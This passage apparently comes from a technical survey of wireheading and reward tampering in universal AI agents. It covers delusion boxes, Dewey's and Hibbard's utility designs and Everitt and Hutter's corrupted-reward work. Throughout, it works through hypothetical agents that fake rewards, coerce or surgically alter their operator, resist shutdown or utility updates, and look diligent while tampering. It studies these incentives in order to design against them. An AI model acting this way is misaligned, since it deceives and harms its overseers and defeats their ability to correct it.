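Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, since it is the only one of the four that behaves as designed. Hibbard objects that its utility function is very specialised, while people want to build agents for many purposes. *AIXIjs* (2017) counts it as an advantage that these agents do not depend on arbitrary reward signals, because knowledge is an objective quantity once someone has chosen the prior and the class of environments. But without a reward signal, an operator who wants her kitchen cleaned has no way to tell the agent what she wants.

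The agent also has no reason to treat her well. It has no use for her approval, so it has no incentive to extort it, but she is a complicated part of the world and therefore worth studying. The agent values experiments for the information they yield, whether or not they are harmful, so it may threaten her to learn how she would respond if it cannot work that out from other evidence.

An agent that seeks information may also seek control, since instruments, energy and freedom of movement all help it to learn. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) gives a theoretical argument, without experiments, that curiosity-driven exploration can lead an agent to acquire power even when this brings no immediate reward. Exploration can also be dangerous for the agent. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) find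 that agents that explore enough to be sure of eventually behaving optimally in any computable environment are, under certain conditions, killed or incapacitated. KL-KSA is somewhat cautious because it avoids inescapable traps, but it does so only to protect its ability to learn.

### When the environment can damage the agent's code

So far the agent has had nothing to lose by using the box. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau place the agent's code in the inner environment, where other things can read and rewrite it. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment still runs the code. Each action now has a third part, a new version of the code, and each percept contains the version that will run next.

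For comparison, they introduce a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at each step if its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. The agent benefits from exploring because it needs to know what could harm it, but they argue that in some environments it will stop exploring. Suppose an action deletes its code for one step. Once the agent considers this likely enough, it never tries the action again, so it will not find out if the action later becomes harmless.

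The reward-maximising agent behaves like the survival agent. Ring and Orseau consider a special case where damage can only turn it into a "simpleton", which repeats one action and sets the box to output 0. Before the damage, the agent uses the box to give itself a reward of 1. Its reward is then 1 exactly as long as its code is intact, which is the survival agent's utility function. This comes close to a proof for an agent that already knows its environment. For a learning agent, Ring and Orseau say only that it is reasonable to expect the same behaviour in the limit.

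Hutter's survival argument therefore gives this agent no reason to avoid the box, which leaves its view of the world intact.

The other agents have a harder choice. If the goal-seeking agent fakes its observations, it can no longer see danger coming. Ring and Orseau think it will either find a safe state first and then use the box, or pursue its goal in the inner environment. They suggest it could reach safety by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The prediction-seeking agent also has reason to keep its code intact, but they suspect it will still find the box appealing, because it risks a wrong prediction whenever it observes the world.

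The knowledge-seeking agent becomes more timid, because a simpleton cannot gather knowledge. Ring and Orseau argue that it still does not become a survival agent, since staying intact is not enough to learn anything. They consider a related agent that gets 1 for every surprise. This agent would never be surprised if it were damaged, but it would not always be surprised even if it stayed intact.

### When a person decides the reward

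The delusion box bypasses the reward-giver. She may judge the robot's work carefully and press the right button, but the box changes the reward afterwards. A robot that uses it doesn't need to deceive or threaten her to get its reward. The box is also far easier to control than a person, who can refuse, notice that something is wrong, or switch the robot off. It runs any program immediately and without using any resources, and by assumption nobody can see what it is doing.

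Suppose the operator switches the robot off if it stops working. Because its actions have separate parts for the world and for the box, the robot can keep cleaning the kitchen while the box sets every reward to 1. Over 1,000 steps it collects a total reward of 1,000 instead of 700, and to the operator it looks diligent. It works only to avoid being switched off, and would stop working if it no longer expected the operator to switch it off for stopping.

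Now suppose she can detect the tampering itself, with a probability of 0.1% after each step, and then switches the robot off permanently. Using the box is then worth about 632, less than the 700 for honest work, so even this small chance of discovery deters the robot from using it. But coercion is worth 891 if it also prevents her from switching the robot off, so watching for tampering gives the robot a reason to coerce her instead.

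*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a similar argument in general terms. An agent that plans to tamper with its reward must ensure that people do not turn off its computer or stop the tampering. Even the possibility of future tampering would therefore give it a strong goal of self-preservation and an incentive to deceive. In the operator example, this holds only if coercion is likely enough to succeed.

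## Replacing reward with a utility function: Dewey's proposal

A robot that coerces its operator and one that sets a delusion box to output a reward of 1 both pursue only reward. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) proposed giving advanced agents a different aim. He was concerned about the "intelligence explosion" that the mathematician I. J. Good had predicted, in which very intelligent agents repeatedly improve themselves and people's future depends on those agents' goals. Dewey defined two replacements for AIXI, one that maximises a fixed utility function and one that learns its utility function from experience.

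### One final goal

A reward maximiser prefers one history to another only if the first contains more reward. Camera images and the operator's words matter to it only as clues to future reward. A designer therefore cannot give it any other final goal (something it pursues for its own sake), and can only try to make the task the best available way to get reward.

Dewey accepted that such an agent may learn to serve human goals because doing so brings reward, but he thought this could not last once the agent was at least as intelligent as a human. It would look for the parts of its environment that generate reward and modify them. If those parts were people, it would try to replace them with a mechanism that gave reward more reliably.

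Suppose the operator in the earlier example gives only 0.7 a step because she withholds reward for imperfect work. Her strictness ties the reward to the task, but it also gives the agent more reason to replace her with a device that always gives 1. Like Wyeth and Hutter, Dewey has to assume that a sufficiently intelligent agent will find a replacement reliable enough to justify the effort of switching.

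Dewey wrote that agents of this kind pursue reward by definition. This is true of AIXI, but a system that people train with reward may come to pursue something else. Abram Demski, who had used Dewey's argument in his own posts, later agreed with a critic who made this point. Demski still worried that reward cannot train a system out of pursuing reward, because a system that accurately models where its reward comes from predicts that reward at least as well as any other system does.

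### A fixed utility function

Dewey's first alternative is the observation-utility maximiser. Let h be a complete history up to step m, and let h<sub>&lt;k</sub> be the history so far. The agent chooses

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{h}U(h)\,P(h\mid h_{<k}\,a).$$

The sum runs over every complete history that begins with the history so far and continues with action a. P is the agent's probability that a given history will occur if it takes action a now. This probability covers the agent's own later actions as well as the percepts. U is the utility function, which scores the whole history. If U adds up the rewards, the agent is a reward maximiser. Otherwise, the percepts need not contain a reward.

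How the designer connects U to the agent matters. Suppose she writes a program that computes U and sends its output to AIXI as reward. AIXI then tries to maximise the program's future output, so it gains by rewriting the program to output the maximum every time. If the agent instead uses the program to score its plans, it uses the present version to score the plan to rewrite the program, and what a later version would output does not raise that score.

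Demski calls the failure of the reward-based design the "easy problem of wireheading". In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, he contrasts Dewey's solution with punishing an agent each time it tries to tamper with its reward. Punishment works only if the designer can foresee or recognise every attempt, even as the agent becomes more capable. Dewey's design makes these punishments unnecessary.

Readers of a draft of Dewey's paper doubted that the two designs differ. Hibbard proposed defining the last reward as the utility of the history and all earlier rewards as zero, which would turn an observation-utility maximiser into a reward maximiser. Dewey answered that a reward comes from the environment, so nobody can set it by definition. Another critic, Curt Welch, argued that any real machine needs hardware to calculate expected utility and could modify that hardware. Dewey replied that the agent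 might have this option but would have no motive to use it, unless U gave a high score to histories in which the agent changes U.

Dewey's reply deals with the incentive but does not protect the hardware from accidents. One reader pointed out that an agent modelled on AIXI, which does not represent itself as part of the world, could accidentally destroy its own hardware.

Defining an agent as an observation-utility maximiser also guarantees nothing about its behaviour, so any protection against manipulation has to come from the choice of utility function U. Dewey proves in a draft that any agent can be written as an observation-utility maximiser. For a given agent, let U be 1 if every action in the history is the one that agent would have chosen, and 0 otherwise. Maximising U then reproduces the agent's behaviour exactly, even if the agent spends its time threatening people.

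### When a best policy exists

Others soon tried to put a utility function into AIXI itself. In *Universal agents and utility functions* (2012), a forum writer called Anja replaced the sum of rewards with a single utility for the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Mennen's *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* followed that December. Wyeth and Hutter say they seem to be the first to treat a general class of utility functions rigorously.

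Dewey's formula stops at step m, but the generalised AIXI may run forever, in which case there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, at any step t, for a utility of 1 − 1/t. Waiting one more step before pressing always gives a higher utility, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring U to be continuous, the condition under which they prove that an optimal policy exists. Continuity means that a long enough initial part of a history determines its utility to any desired precision, so very late events make very little difference, as with a discounted sum of rewards. The utility function in the button example is not continuous, because an agent that has waited a million steps could still end up with almost 1 or with 0.

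The condition excludes some goals that a designer might want. Suppose U is 1 if the robot never coerces the operator and 0 if it ever does. One act of coercion could reduce the score from 1 to 0 however long the robot has behaved well, so U is not continuous. An optimal policy may still exist, but the theorem does not guarantee it. A penalty that halves with every step would satisfy the condition, but it would do little to discourage coercion in the distant future.

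A second difficulty comes from the missing probability that also misled the entropy-seeking agent. Probability is missing because some programs produce percepts for a while and then stop, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. Suppose AIXI gives percept A a probability of 0.5 and percept B a probability of 0.3, which leaves 0.2 unassigned. The utility will be 1 after A and 0.5 after B.

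Many authors treat the missing 0.2 as a chance that the agent dies. The designer must then assign a utility to a history that ends here. If she chooses 0, the expected utility is 0.65, and if she chooses 1, it is 0.85. Her choice affects how hard the agent will try to stay alive.

Wyeth and Hutter suggest that the gap could instead represent ignorance. The missing 0.2 might belong to A, to B, or partly to each, and the agent considers every way of distributing it. They study an agent that assumes the worst distribution and chooses the policy that does best under it. Here the worst distribution gives all 0.2 to B, so the expected utility is 0.75. When rewards are never negative and can be zero, this rule gives the same value as the usual formula for AIXI, because the worst continuation gives the agent no further reward.

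The second approach also makes values easier to approximate. Suppose U is continuous and a computer can approximate both U and the probabilities from below, with estimates that only rise towards the true numbers. Wyeth and Hutter show that a computer can then approximate the expected utility of the best policy in the same way. This can fail if the designer treats the gap as death and allows negative rewards. Being able to approximate this value does not make the agent itself computable.

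Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and admit that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth describes the work as an early conference paper without complete proofs. The designer must still choose the utility function, since the theorem applies equally to one that rewards threats and one that penalises them.

### Learning what to value

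A designer may be unable to write down what she wants. Dewey's second agent, the value learner, therefore begins with many candidate utility functions and chooses

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{h}P_1(h\mid h_{<k}\,a)\sum_{U}U(h)\,P_2(U\mid h).$$

P<sub>1</sub> is the probability of a history, as before. P<sub>2</sub> is the probability that U is the right utility function, given that history. The inner sum is the average of the history's scores under all the candidate utility functions, weighted by P<sub>2</sub>.

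*Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone delivering a sandwich to a customer who may be at home or at work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each place is equally likely and a delivery to the right place is worth 1. If the drone flies straight to one of them, its expected utility is 0.5. If it first checks where the customer is, the delay reduces the value of the delivery to 0.9, so its expected utility is 0.9. The drone checks because P<sub>2</sub> depends on the complete history, including evidence it has not yet collected.

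The inner sum assigns one number to each history, so it is a utility function on histories. A value learner is therefore an observation-utility maximiser with a particular U. This helps the designer, who has to supply candidate utility functions and a rule for weighing evidence instead of the finished function. Dewey concluded that this is in some ways less demanding.

### When the agents coerce the operator

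Suppose the robot's percepts are accurate and U counts the steps on which it does its work properly, an average of 0.7 per step. Over a horizon of m steps, it can expect 0.7m if it keeps working. If it tries to coerce the operator and returns to work after succeeding, it can expect only 0.63(m − 10). This is less than 0.7m for every m, so the robot keeps working.

A value learner also declines to coerce the operator if, under P<sub>2</sub>, what she says under threat is no evidence of what she wants. But if her words count as evidence whatever the circumstances, the robot could force her to say that she wants it to sit still, a goal it can satisfy perfectly at every step. Let q be the probability that P<sub>2</sub> then assigns to this goal. If the robot sits still after the threat, coercion is worth 0.9q(m − 10). The robot never has an incentive to coerce her if q is at most 7/9 (about 0.78).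 At q = 0.9, it coerces her whenever at least 74 steps remain.

With 1,000 steps left, the expected totals are as follows.

| What the robot maximises | Working | Coercion |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 700 | 891 |
| Work done, with accurate percepts | 700 | 624 |
| Camera images of finished work, which a coerced operator will stage at every step | 700 | 891 |
| Learned utility, ignoring answers under threat | 700 | 624 |
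| Learned utility, with q = 0.9 | 700 | 802 |

Even the robot in the second row may coerce the operator, because she might shut it down. With the 1% risk of shutdown from the earlier example, honest work is worth about 70, while coercion that also disables the switch is worth about 564. This is true even though the robot goes back to its ordinary work afterward. The same incentive arises if she discovers a mistake in U and wants to replace it, because the robot judges the replacement by the old U. A value learner might treat her decision as evidence about the right utility function, but only if P<sub>2</sub> is defined that way.

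### A utility function that percepts can fool

The main weakness of a utility function on histories, shown in the third row of the table, is that it can depend only on actions and percepts, and percepts can be false. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has such a utility function, and the agent uses the delusion box.

Demski's example is an agent that learns from pictures to recognise when someone has built a bridge. It could satisfy its goal by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its own camera. Its designers could add training examples of a television in front of the camera, labelled as failures. But they cannot anticipate every trick, especially if the agent keeps learning while its criterion for success stays fixed.

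Unlike a function on the latest image, a function on the whole history can give a low score to a history in which the robot carries a screen to its camera, even if the final image is perfect. But the designer must know which sequences of actions amount to deception, and she may not recognise one that the robot invents.

### Where the evidence rule comes from

Dewey claimed that a value learner can learn and maximise any initially unknown utility function, as long as its designers tell it what counts as evidence about that function, but he did not provide a rule for this. One reader complained that he had left both probability functions unspecified and that such gaps can hide a design's problems.

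A badly chosen rule can also give the agent a reason to influence what it learns. Armstrong (2015) works out when this happens for some types of agents in *Motivated Value Selection*, and constructs an agent that is indifferent to what it learns. A rule that defines the right utility function as whatever people currently want has a similar weakness. If a drug made people want nothing except more of the drug, the agent could give it to them and then easily satisfy them.

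Demski's *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* distinguishes the easy problem of wireheading, in which the agent wireheads itself, from the hard problem, in which it wireheads people. Making the agent uncertain about the utility function U, as Dewey proposes, does not obviously solve the hard problem, since the designer still has to set up that uncertainty correctly.

Even when people give honest evidence, it may not identify the intended goal. Suppose people label recorded situations as bridges or not bridges, and the agent knows what physically happened in each one. The hypothesis that "bridge" means "a situation that these people labelled as a bridge" fits the labels at least as well as the intended meaning does. More examples cannot rule it out, because to contradict it people would have to give the same situation two opposite labels. Demski suggests asking people to judge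 imaginary cases, including worlds where nobody is labelling bridges, but the agent would then have to explain its concepts in a way people can understand.

Demski also discusses approval-directed agents, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano has examined. Such an agent chooses each action according to how much a person would approve of it, without planning to increase her approval later. The designer must trust the agent's model of the person's judgement, and the agent may perform worse than one that plans ahead.

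An agent with a fixed utility function can still face the hard problem if the function is too difficult to compute. Demski imagines an AI that wants to do whatever an ideal human society would decide after careful deliberation. The AI cannot simulate the society, so it must reason about what the society would decide. Suppose it concludes that the society would build a simulation containing an exact copy of the AI, and that the copy could escape and take control of the deliberations. The AI might then choose to escape from any such simulation, because its copy would do the same and make the society adopt goals that are easy to satisfy. Demski thinks the AI should ignore any influence its choices have on its estimate of its own utility function.

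Finally, people's goals may refer to things that the agent's model does not contain. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* describes the difficulty of specifying what a person's values refer to in the physical world, rather than her own estimate of whether they are satisfied. Demski gives the example of depression, which a person may think of as a single condition, while a more detailed model might contain only many symptoms that reinforce one another. An AI with the more detailed model could mistakenly try to convince people that depression has been cured. He suggests that the AI use models that people have reason to believe track depression better than they can themselves, much as a patient might trust an expert psychiatrist's diagnosis over her own.

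## Utility computed from a model of the world and of the person: Hibbard's proposal

A robot that scores its percepts can get a high score from a staged picture of a clean kitchen. Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed in 2012 that the robot should instead score the kitchen in its model of the world. He then applied the same idea to people by having the agent score futures according to how the people in its model would judge them.

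The idea came from introspection. Hibbard wrote that his dogs were out of sight, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged them to be reasonably happy. He based this judgement on his beliefs about the world, although he had formed those beliefs from past observations.

### From history to model to utility

AIXI keeps every program that fits its history. Hibbard's agent selects the single program q that best explains the history h, and this program may include chance:

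$$\lambda(h)=\arg\max_q P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q).$$

P(h | q) is the probability that q produces the observations in h when the agent takes the actions in h. The prior weight ρ(q) is smaller for longer programs. *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* proves that a computer could always complete this search. A lookup table that lists the observations reproduces the history with certainty. Any program longer than the table has a lower score even if it fits perfectly, so the computer has finitely many programs to check, though far too many in practice.

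The chosen program has internal states, such as whether the kitchen floor is dirty, and the designer defines utility on these:

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z).$$

Here z is one possible history of the internal states. The agent averages the utility over these histories, weighting each by its probability given what the agent has done and seen.

Suppose utility is 1 when the floor is clean and 0 otherwise, and the robot thinks there is a 10% chance that the floor is clean. If the robot tells a delusion box to show a clean floor, the utility it computes stays at 0.1, because its history includes that instruction and it has learned that the box shows the same picture whether the floor is clean or dirty. Dewey's designer had to know which sequences of actions amount to deception, but this robot works that out as it learns what its actions do.

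### A guessing game with a delusion box

Hibbard's worked example has three variables, s, r and v, each either true or false. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The variable s becomes true if exactly one of r and v was true, and false otherwise, except that 1% of the time it takes the opposite value. One display shows s and another shows v, but nothing shows r. The agent guesses r at every step and gets a utility of 1 if it is right. It can also overwrite both displays with values of its choice, which gives it a small delusion box.

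Nobody tells the agent about these variables. The designer defines the agent's target only as the environment variable that the agent does not observe. A training utility function initially makes the agent explore. The displays usually repeat a seven-step sequence, which two true-or-false variables could not produce alone. If the agent overwrites the displays for a few steps and then stops, the sequence usually continues as if uninterrupted, so something other than the displays must store the current position in the sequence. Hibbard used a short program to check the alternative rules of the same length, and only the true rules produced the sequence. With enough training, the agent almost certainly learns the true model, and the designer's description then identifies r.

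Hibbard proves that an agent with this model never overwrites the displays, because overwriting them would leave r unchanged and hide information the agent needs for its guesses. He puts its accuracy at 99% if it keeps watching and 50% if it keeps the displays overwritten. Under his rules, a watching agent could even be right every time, because r repeats the value of s from one step earlier. An agent that stops watching loses accuracy gradually. If it knew all three variables when it stopped, it would still guess correctly about 66% of the time after 100 steps.

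In another of his examples, the agent has to predict a variable that the display does show. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. An agent that watches the display is right 87.5% of the time, while one that overwrites it is right half the time. If utility depended on the display instead of the variable, the agent could guess anything, overwrite the display to match, and be counted right every time.

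### What the designer must know in advance

*Exploratory Engineering in AI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) gives three conditions for avoiding wireheading in this way. The agent must have some prior knowledge of an environment that involves chance, it must use a utility function instead of a reward function, and the utility function must refer to the agent's model of the environment.

Chance matters because it gives the agent a reason to keep observing the world. In a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model could predict everything without observing, so it would no longer lose anything by falsifying its observations, though it would still gain nothing.

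The foreknowledge is harder to supply. In chess, a designer can program the whole model and define utility on it directly. If she knows nothing about the environment, she cannot define a model-based utility function at all. The physical world falls between these cases, because she knows that it contains people, buildings and illnesses, and can give the agent text, images or recordings of them to match to parts of its model. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy, which requires the agent to find both the man and his health in a model that nobody designed. The description may match nothing, or several things. Hibbard accepts that his approach will not work in arbitrary environments, which means it lacks the generality that defines a universal agent.

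The agent's model can also be wrong. Hibbard imagines an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots itself while trying to dry its hair. In the same way, a robot that mistook the delusion box for a cleaning machine would use it. He presents his result as a demonstration by examples, without a proof for any broad class of agents.

### When the person herself is altered

Hibbard did not think designers could write down what people value. He described an experiment in which men chose between photographs of two women's faces. The researchers sometimes secretly handed a man the photograph he had rejected, and many of the men happily explained why they had preferred it. Translation software that learned from examples of real language had become more accurate than software that followed linguists' rules, so Hibbard suggested that an agent learn human values statistically too. It could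 then choose futures that the people in its model would rate highly.

Human-supplied reward gives the agent a reason to change the people who supply it, which Hibbard calls corrupting the reward generator. In his illustration, an AI that is rewarded for helping a man operates on the man's brain so that it will be rewarded whether it helps him or not. A better model of the world does not prevent this, because the man really does approve after the operation, and an accurate model would include his approval.

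Hibbard's own first proposal had this flaw. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) suggested that AI learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and that its behaviour be reinforced by this happiness. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a powerful AI trained this way might fill space with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces, which could pass the learned test without making anyone happy. By the time he wrote *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard conceded that such an AI might alter people to make them express more happiness. A more accurate test for happiness might reject the molecular pictures, but it would still accept a real smile on an altered person.

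### Present people judge future worlds

Hibbard's solution is to separate the person who judges from the world that she judges. Let u<sub>d</sub>(z)(w) be the value that person d, as she is in model state z, gives to her situation in world w. The design that fails uses the future state z′ for both, so the future person rates her own life. Hibbard replaces

$$u_d(z')(h_d(z'))\quad\text{with}\quad u_d(z_m)(h_d(z')),$$

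where z<sub>m</sub> is a state at the end of the history so far, and h<sub>d</sub>(z′) is what happens to person d in the future. The full utility function then has three arguments, u(h<sub>m</sub>, h<sub>x</sub>, h′).

| Argument | What it determines | Can the agent's later actions change it? |
|---|---|---|
| h<sub>m</sub> | The model, which the agent learns from this history | No |
| h<sub>x</sub> | When the people who judge are taken from | No, if set to the present |
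| h′ | The future that they judge | Yes |

When the agent plans, it sets both h<sub>m</sub> and h<sub>x</sub> to the history so far. It can still alter the people in h′, but doing so no longer alters the judges.

Suppose the robot in the operator example could perform surgery on the operator's brain instead of threatening her, with the same 10-step delay and 90% chance of success. Afterwards she would rate everything at 1. With 1,000 steps left, honest work is worth 700, and surgery is worth 891 by the altered operator's ratings. If the robot uses her present ratings instead, and she rates life after the surgery at 0.05, surgery is worth only about 45. The robot would operate only if she now rated that life above about 0.79. The design therefore allows changes to people if they now rate the results highly enough. For example, the robot has a reason to cure the operator's depression if she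 would welcome a cure.

To get these ratings, the agent runs two copies of its model, one with the person as she is now and one with the future world. It connects them with pictures and sound so that the simulated person can explore a short stretch of that future and rate it between 0 and 1.

The utility function combines the ratings of everyone on a list that the designers compile. Hibbard fixes the list as of the moment the agent plans, because otherwise the agent could gain by creating people who are easy to please. A dead person's rating counts as 0. If the agent dropped the dead from the average, it could raise its utility by causing the deaths of people who gave low ratings. Hibbard gives more weight to raising low ratings than to raising high ones, but he rejects counting only the lowest rating, because one dead or permanently dissatisfied person could then make it almost impossible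 for the agent to improve its score.

### Learning before acting

The three-argument function needs an accurate model of people, and producing one takes a powerful learner. But it is dangerous to let a powerful agent act before it knows what people value. Hibbard therefore divides the work between two agents.

1. The first agent only observes and learns. It watches people talk to many simpler surrogate agents, each of which communicates with a single person and never with the other surrogates. None of them can therefore build up a model of society as a whole. After a period that the designers choose, the first agent reports its model.
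2. The second agent acts. It uses the reported model to predict outcomes and to find out how people would rate them.

Hibbard includes the surrogates because an accurate model must include the effects of actions, which pure observation might not reveal. He proves that the first agent reports its model accurately and does nothing else. It looks for the program that best fits a completed history, so its report cannot change any program's score. It also makes no predictions, so it does not consider how people will use the report.

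The proof covers an agent that can only report. It assumes the surrogates are safe and does not extend to the second agent, which plans and acts. People may also respond to a very powerful agent in ways they never responded to the surrogates, so the model could be least reliable about the situations the second agent creates.

Hibbard says he cannot prove that the second agent avoids all unintended behaviour, but he argues that it will not cause human extinction, since every sane person would give extinction almost the lowest possible rating. This argument holds only if the agent foresees that its actions would cause extinction and its simulated people respond as real people would. He concedes that the design is intrusive, because the agent has to observe everyone closely enough to model them.

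### Ratings of an unfamiliar world

The simulated people see and hear a future without living in it. Hibbard thinks that an immersive view can show a good deal about someone's health, freedom and happiness, and that people as a group would give catastrophes low ratings. His argument is more convincing for an obvious disaster than for a subtle change in what people want.

The short viewing period makes the problem worse. In the surgery example, the operator would see the surgery if she viewed the steps when it happens, but at any later step she might see only a contented woman in a clean kitchen. If she rated those later steps at 0.9, surgery would be worth about 802, and the robot would perform it. To prevent this, the view has to show her how the woman came to be contented. A person from the past might also give a good future a low rating because she did not understand it.

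### Whose values, and from when

If the agent never updated the judges, it would keep serving the values people held when it started. Hibbard compares this to running today's world according to the prejudices of past centuries. In 2012 he thought the agent should relearn people's values periodically, but warned that this might carry its own risks. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, he concludes that it must, because losing touch with people's changing values is the greater risk.

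Updating brings back some of the danger that the three-argument function was meant to remove. Each update makes people as they are at that time the judges, including anyone the agent has already influenced. Under its current utility function, the agent gains nothing by making people easier to please later. But if it has changed them by accident, or as a side effect of something earlier judges approved, the update incorporates their new values without any check.

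Like Dewey's agent with a fixed utility function, the agent judges any replacement by the function it has now, so it may also have a reason to prevent the update. It could disable the update or keep people from changing their minds. Hibbard makes updating part of the agent's definition, so the agent does not choose whether to do it. He admits that an agent might still act to remove the updates from its definition, which Armstrong calls motivated value selection. Hibbard later proposed an agent that also models itself, partly to solve this problem.

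## Treating reward as evidence that may be corrupted

Dewey's value learner needs a rule for what counts as evidence about the right utility function, which he left to the designer. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter propose using the reward itself as evidence. A person who rewards an agent for winning at chess tells it something about what she wants. The agent then tries to bring about what she wants, using the reward only as information, but if it can forge the reward, it can also forge that information.

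### Two sets of beliefs

In the model, the reward-giver has a utility function u* that the agent does not know. She looks at the state of the world, s, and assigns it the reward u*(s), called the inner reward. The agent receives only the observed reward r, which its actions can falsify, as with the delusion box. For simplicity, the agent acts once and receives one reward.

The agent uses one set of beliefs, B, to make predictions. B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability of observing reward r in that state. These predictions take tampering into account, so an agent that has fixed its reward sensor at 1 predicts that it will observe a reward of 1.

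A second set of beliefs, C, concerns the right utility function. It starts from a prior C(u) and takes every reward at face value. If the agent observes r in state s, it rules out every utility function that does not assign exactly r to s. The value of an action is then

$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{r}B(r\mid s)\sum_{u}u(s)\,C(u\mid s,r).$$

### Evidence that the agent makes itself

Everitt and Hutter use a chess example to show what can go wrong if the agent may choose any action. The agent can reach a neutral position, which is worth 0, or lose the game. It assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function that values losing at −1, and 1/3 to one that values losing at 1. Losing without tampering with the reward sensor therefore has an expected value of −1/3. But the agent can also lose and set the sensor to 1. Only the second utility function assigns 1 to a lost game, so the agent would become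 certain that this function is correct. The lost game would then be worth 1, so the agent plans to lose and set the sensor.

The same happens in general. After the agent observes r, every remaining utility function assigns r to the state, so the expected utility is r. The unrestricted agent therefore ranks its actions exactly as a reward maximiser would, even though it was meant to use reward only as evidence.

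### Consistency-preserving actions

Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to restrict the agent's choice. An action is consistency-preserving if, for every state s that it might lead to and every reward r,

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s).$$

The left side is the probability the agent assigns to seeing this reward. The right side is the probability of this reward if it were an honest report, given what the agent believes about the reward-giver's wishes. In the chess example, an agent that has lost and rigged its sensor is certain of a reward of 1, but an honest report would be 1 with probability only 1/3, so the restriction rules this action out. The agent may still lose without rigging the sensor, but that is worth −1/3, so it chooses the neutral position.

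For an agent that picks the best consistency-preserving action, Everitt and Hutter prove that the value reduces to

$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s).$$

The observed reward no longer appears in the quantity the agent maximizes, so the agent gains nothing by falsifying it. The proof works because the agent's average belief after seeing the reward must equal its belief before. This requirement is closely related to what Armstrong calls conservation of expected ethics. The agent can still learn from the reward it actually receives. In Everitt and Hutter's comparison, deciding to look in the fridge should not change your belief about whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should.

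A designer could instead build an agent that maximises this last formula directly and updates C after each reward. But like Hibbard's agent, the agent would have a reason to prevent later updates.

### What the designer has to supply

The designer must supply a prior C(u) that agrees with the agent's predictions in every state where the reward is uncorrupted, but she doesn't have to list the actions that count as tampering. Everitt and Hutter suggest deriving the prior from a few states where she knows the reward is uncorrupted, perhaps by running the agent under close supervision. Each state gives one equation per possible reward, so with n utility functions and k rewards she needs at least n/k states.

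In the toy experiment, with 10 utility functions and 7 rewards, two well-chosen states were enough. The agent could choose among 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four reward channels. One channel was honest, one reversed the sign, one always gave −3 and one always gave 3, the maximum. A reward maximiser always chose the channel that gave 3. For the restricted agent, only the honest channel passed the test under most settings.

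Some false reward channels can satisfy the condition. In the chess example, a sensor that swapped 1 and −1 would do so if the two utility functions were equally likely, and the agent would learn the opposite of what the reward-giver wants. The agent has no incentive to swap the signs, and Everitt and Hutter assume that rewards stay accurate unless it deliberately interferes. The restriction can also be too strict, because it applies to every state that has any chance of occurring. If each action carries a small risk of a faulty reading, the agent may have no permitted action left. Everitt and Hutter ask whether a condition that holds only on average would be enough, and they leave the extension to many steps as an open question.

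The model can cover a threat against the operator if we treat the reward she sends under threat as a falsified version of the one she would have given freely. The robot would expect the threat to produce a reward of 1 for a dirty kitchen, see that an honest reward would rarely be 1, and rule out the threat. The model does not cover brain surgery that changes what she wants, because it treats her true utility function u* as fixed.

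### Rewards that are already false

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, drop the assumption that rewards are honest until the agent interferes. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. Each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, which corresponds to the intended reward. A corruption function c<sub>s</sub> turns it into the observed reward:

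$$\hat R(s)=c_s(\dot R(s)).$$

The agent knows which state it is in, but not the true reward or the corruption function. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives a reading of 1. The corruption function for the shower maps every true reward to 1. The definition of corruption also covers badly written reward rules. In a boat-racing game, a trained agent earned a high score by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, but it lost every race.

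Everitt and colleagues measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knows everything about its environment. They prove a "no free lunch" theorem, which states that if any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each environment with another whose true rewards are reversed. Suppose there are only two states, the shower and the kitchen, and the robot can choose either at each step. It observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. These readings are correct in one environment, but in the other the true reward is 0 in the shower and 1 in the kitchen. The robot observes the same rewards in both environments, so it behaves the same way.

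If the robot spends a fraction f of its time in the shower, it earns f per step in the first environment and 1 − f in the second. The best policy would earn 1 in either, so the robot's regret is 1 − f in the first and f in the second. At least one of these must be 1/2 or more, while the worst possible policy has a regret of 1. Choosing by coin flip gives a regret of 1/2 in both environments, so no policy has a lower worst-case regret.

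### Why more readings do not help

To make learning possible, Everitt and colleagues assume that some states are known to be safe and that at most q of the others are corrupt. They also assume an easy environment, in which the agent can reach every state and stay there, and many states have a high true reward.

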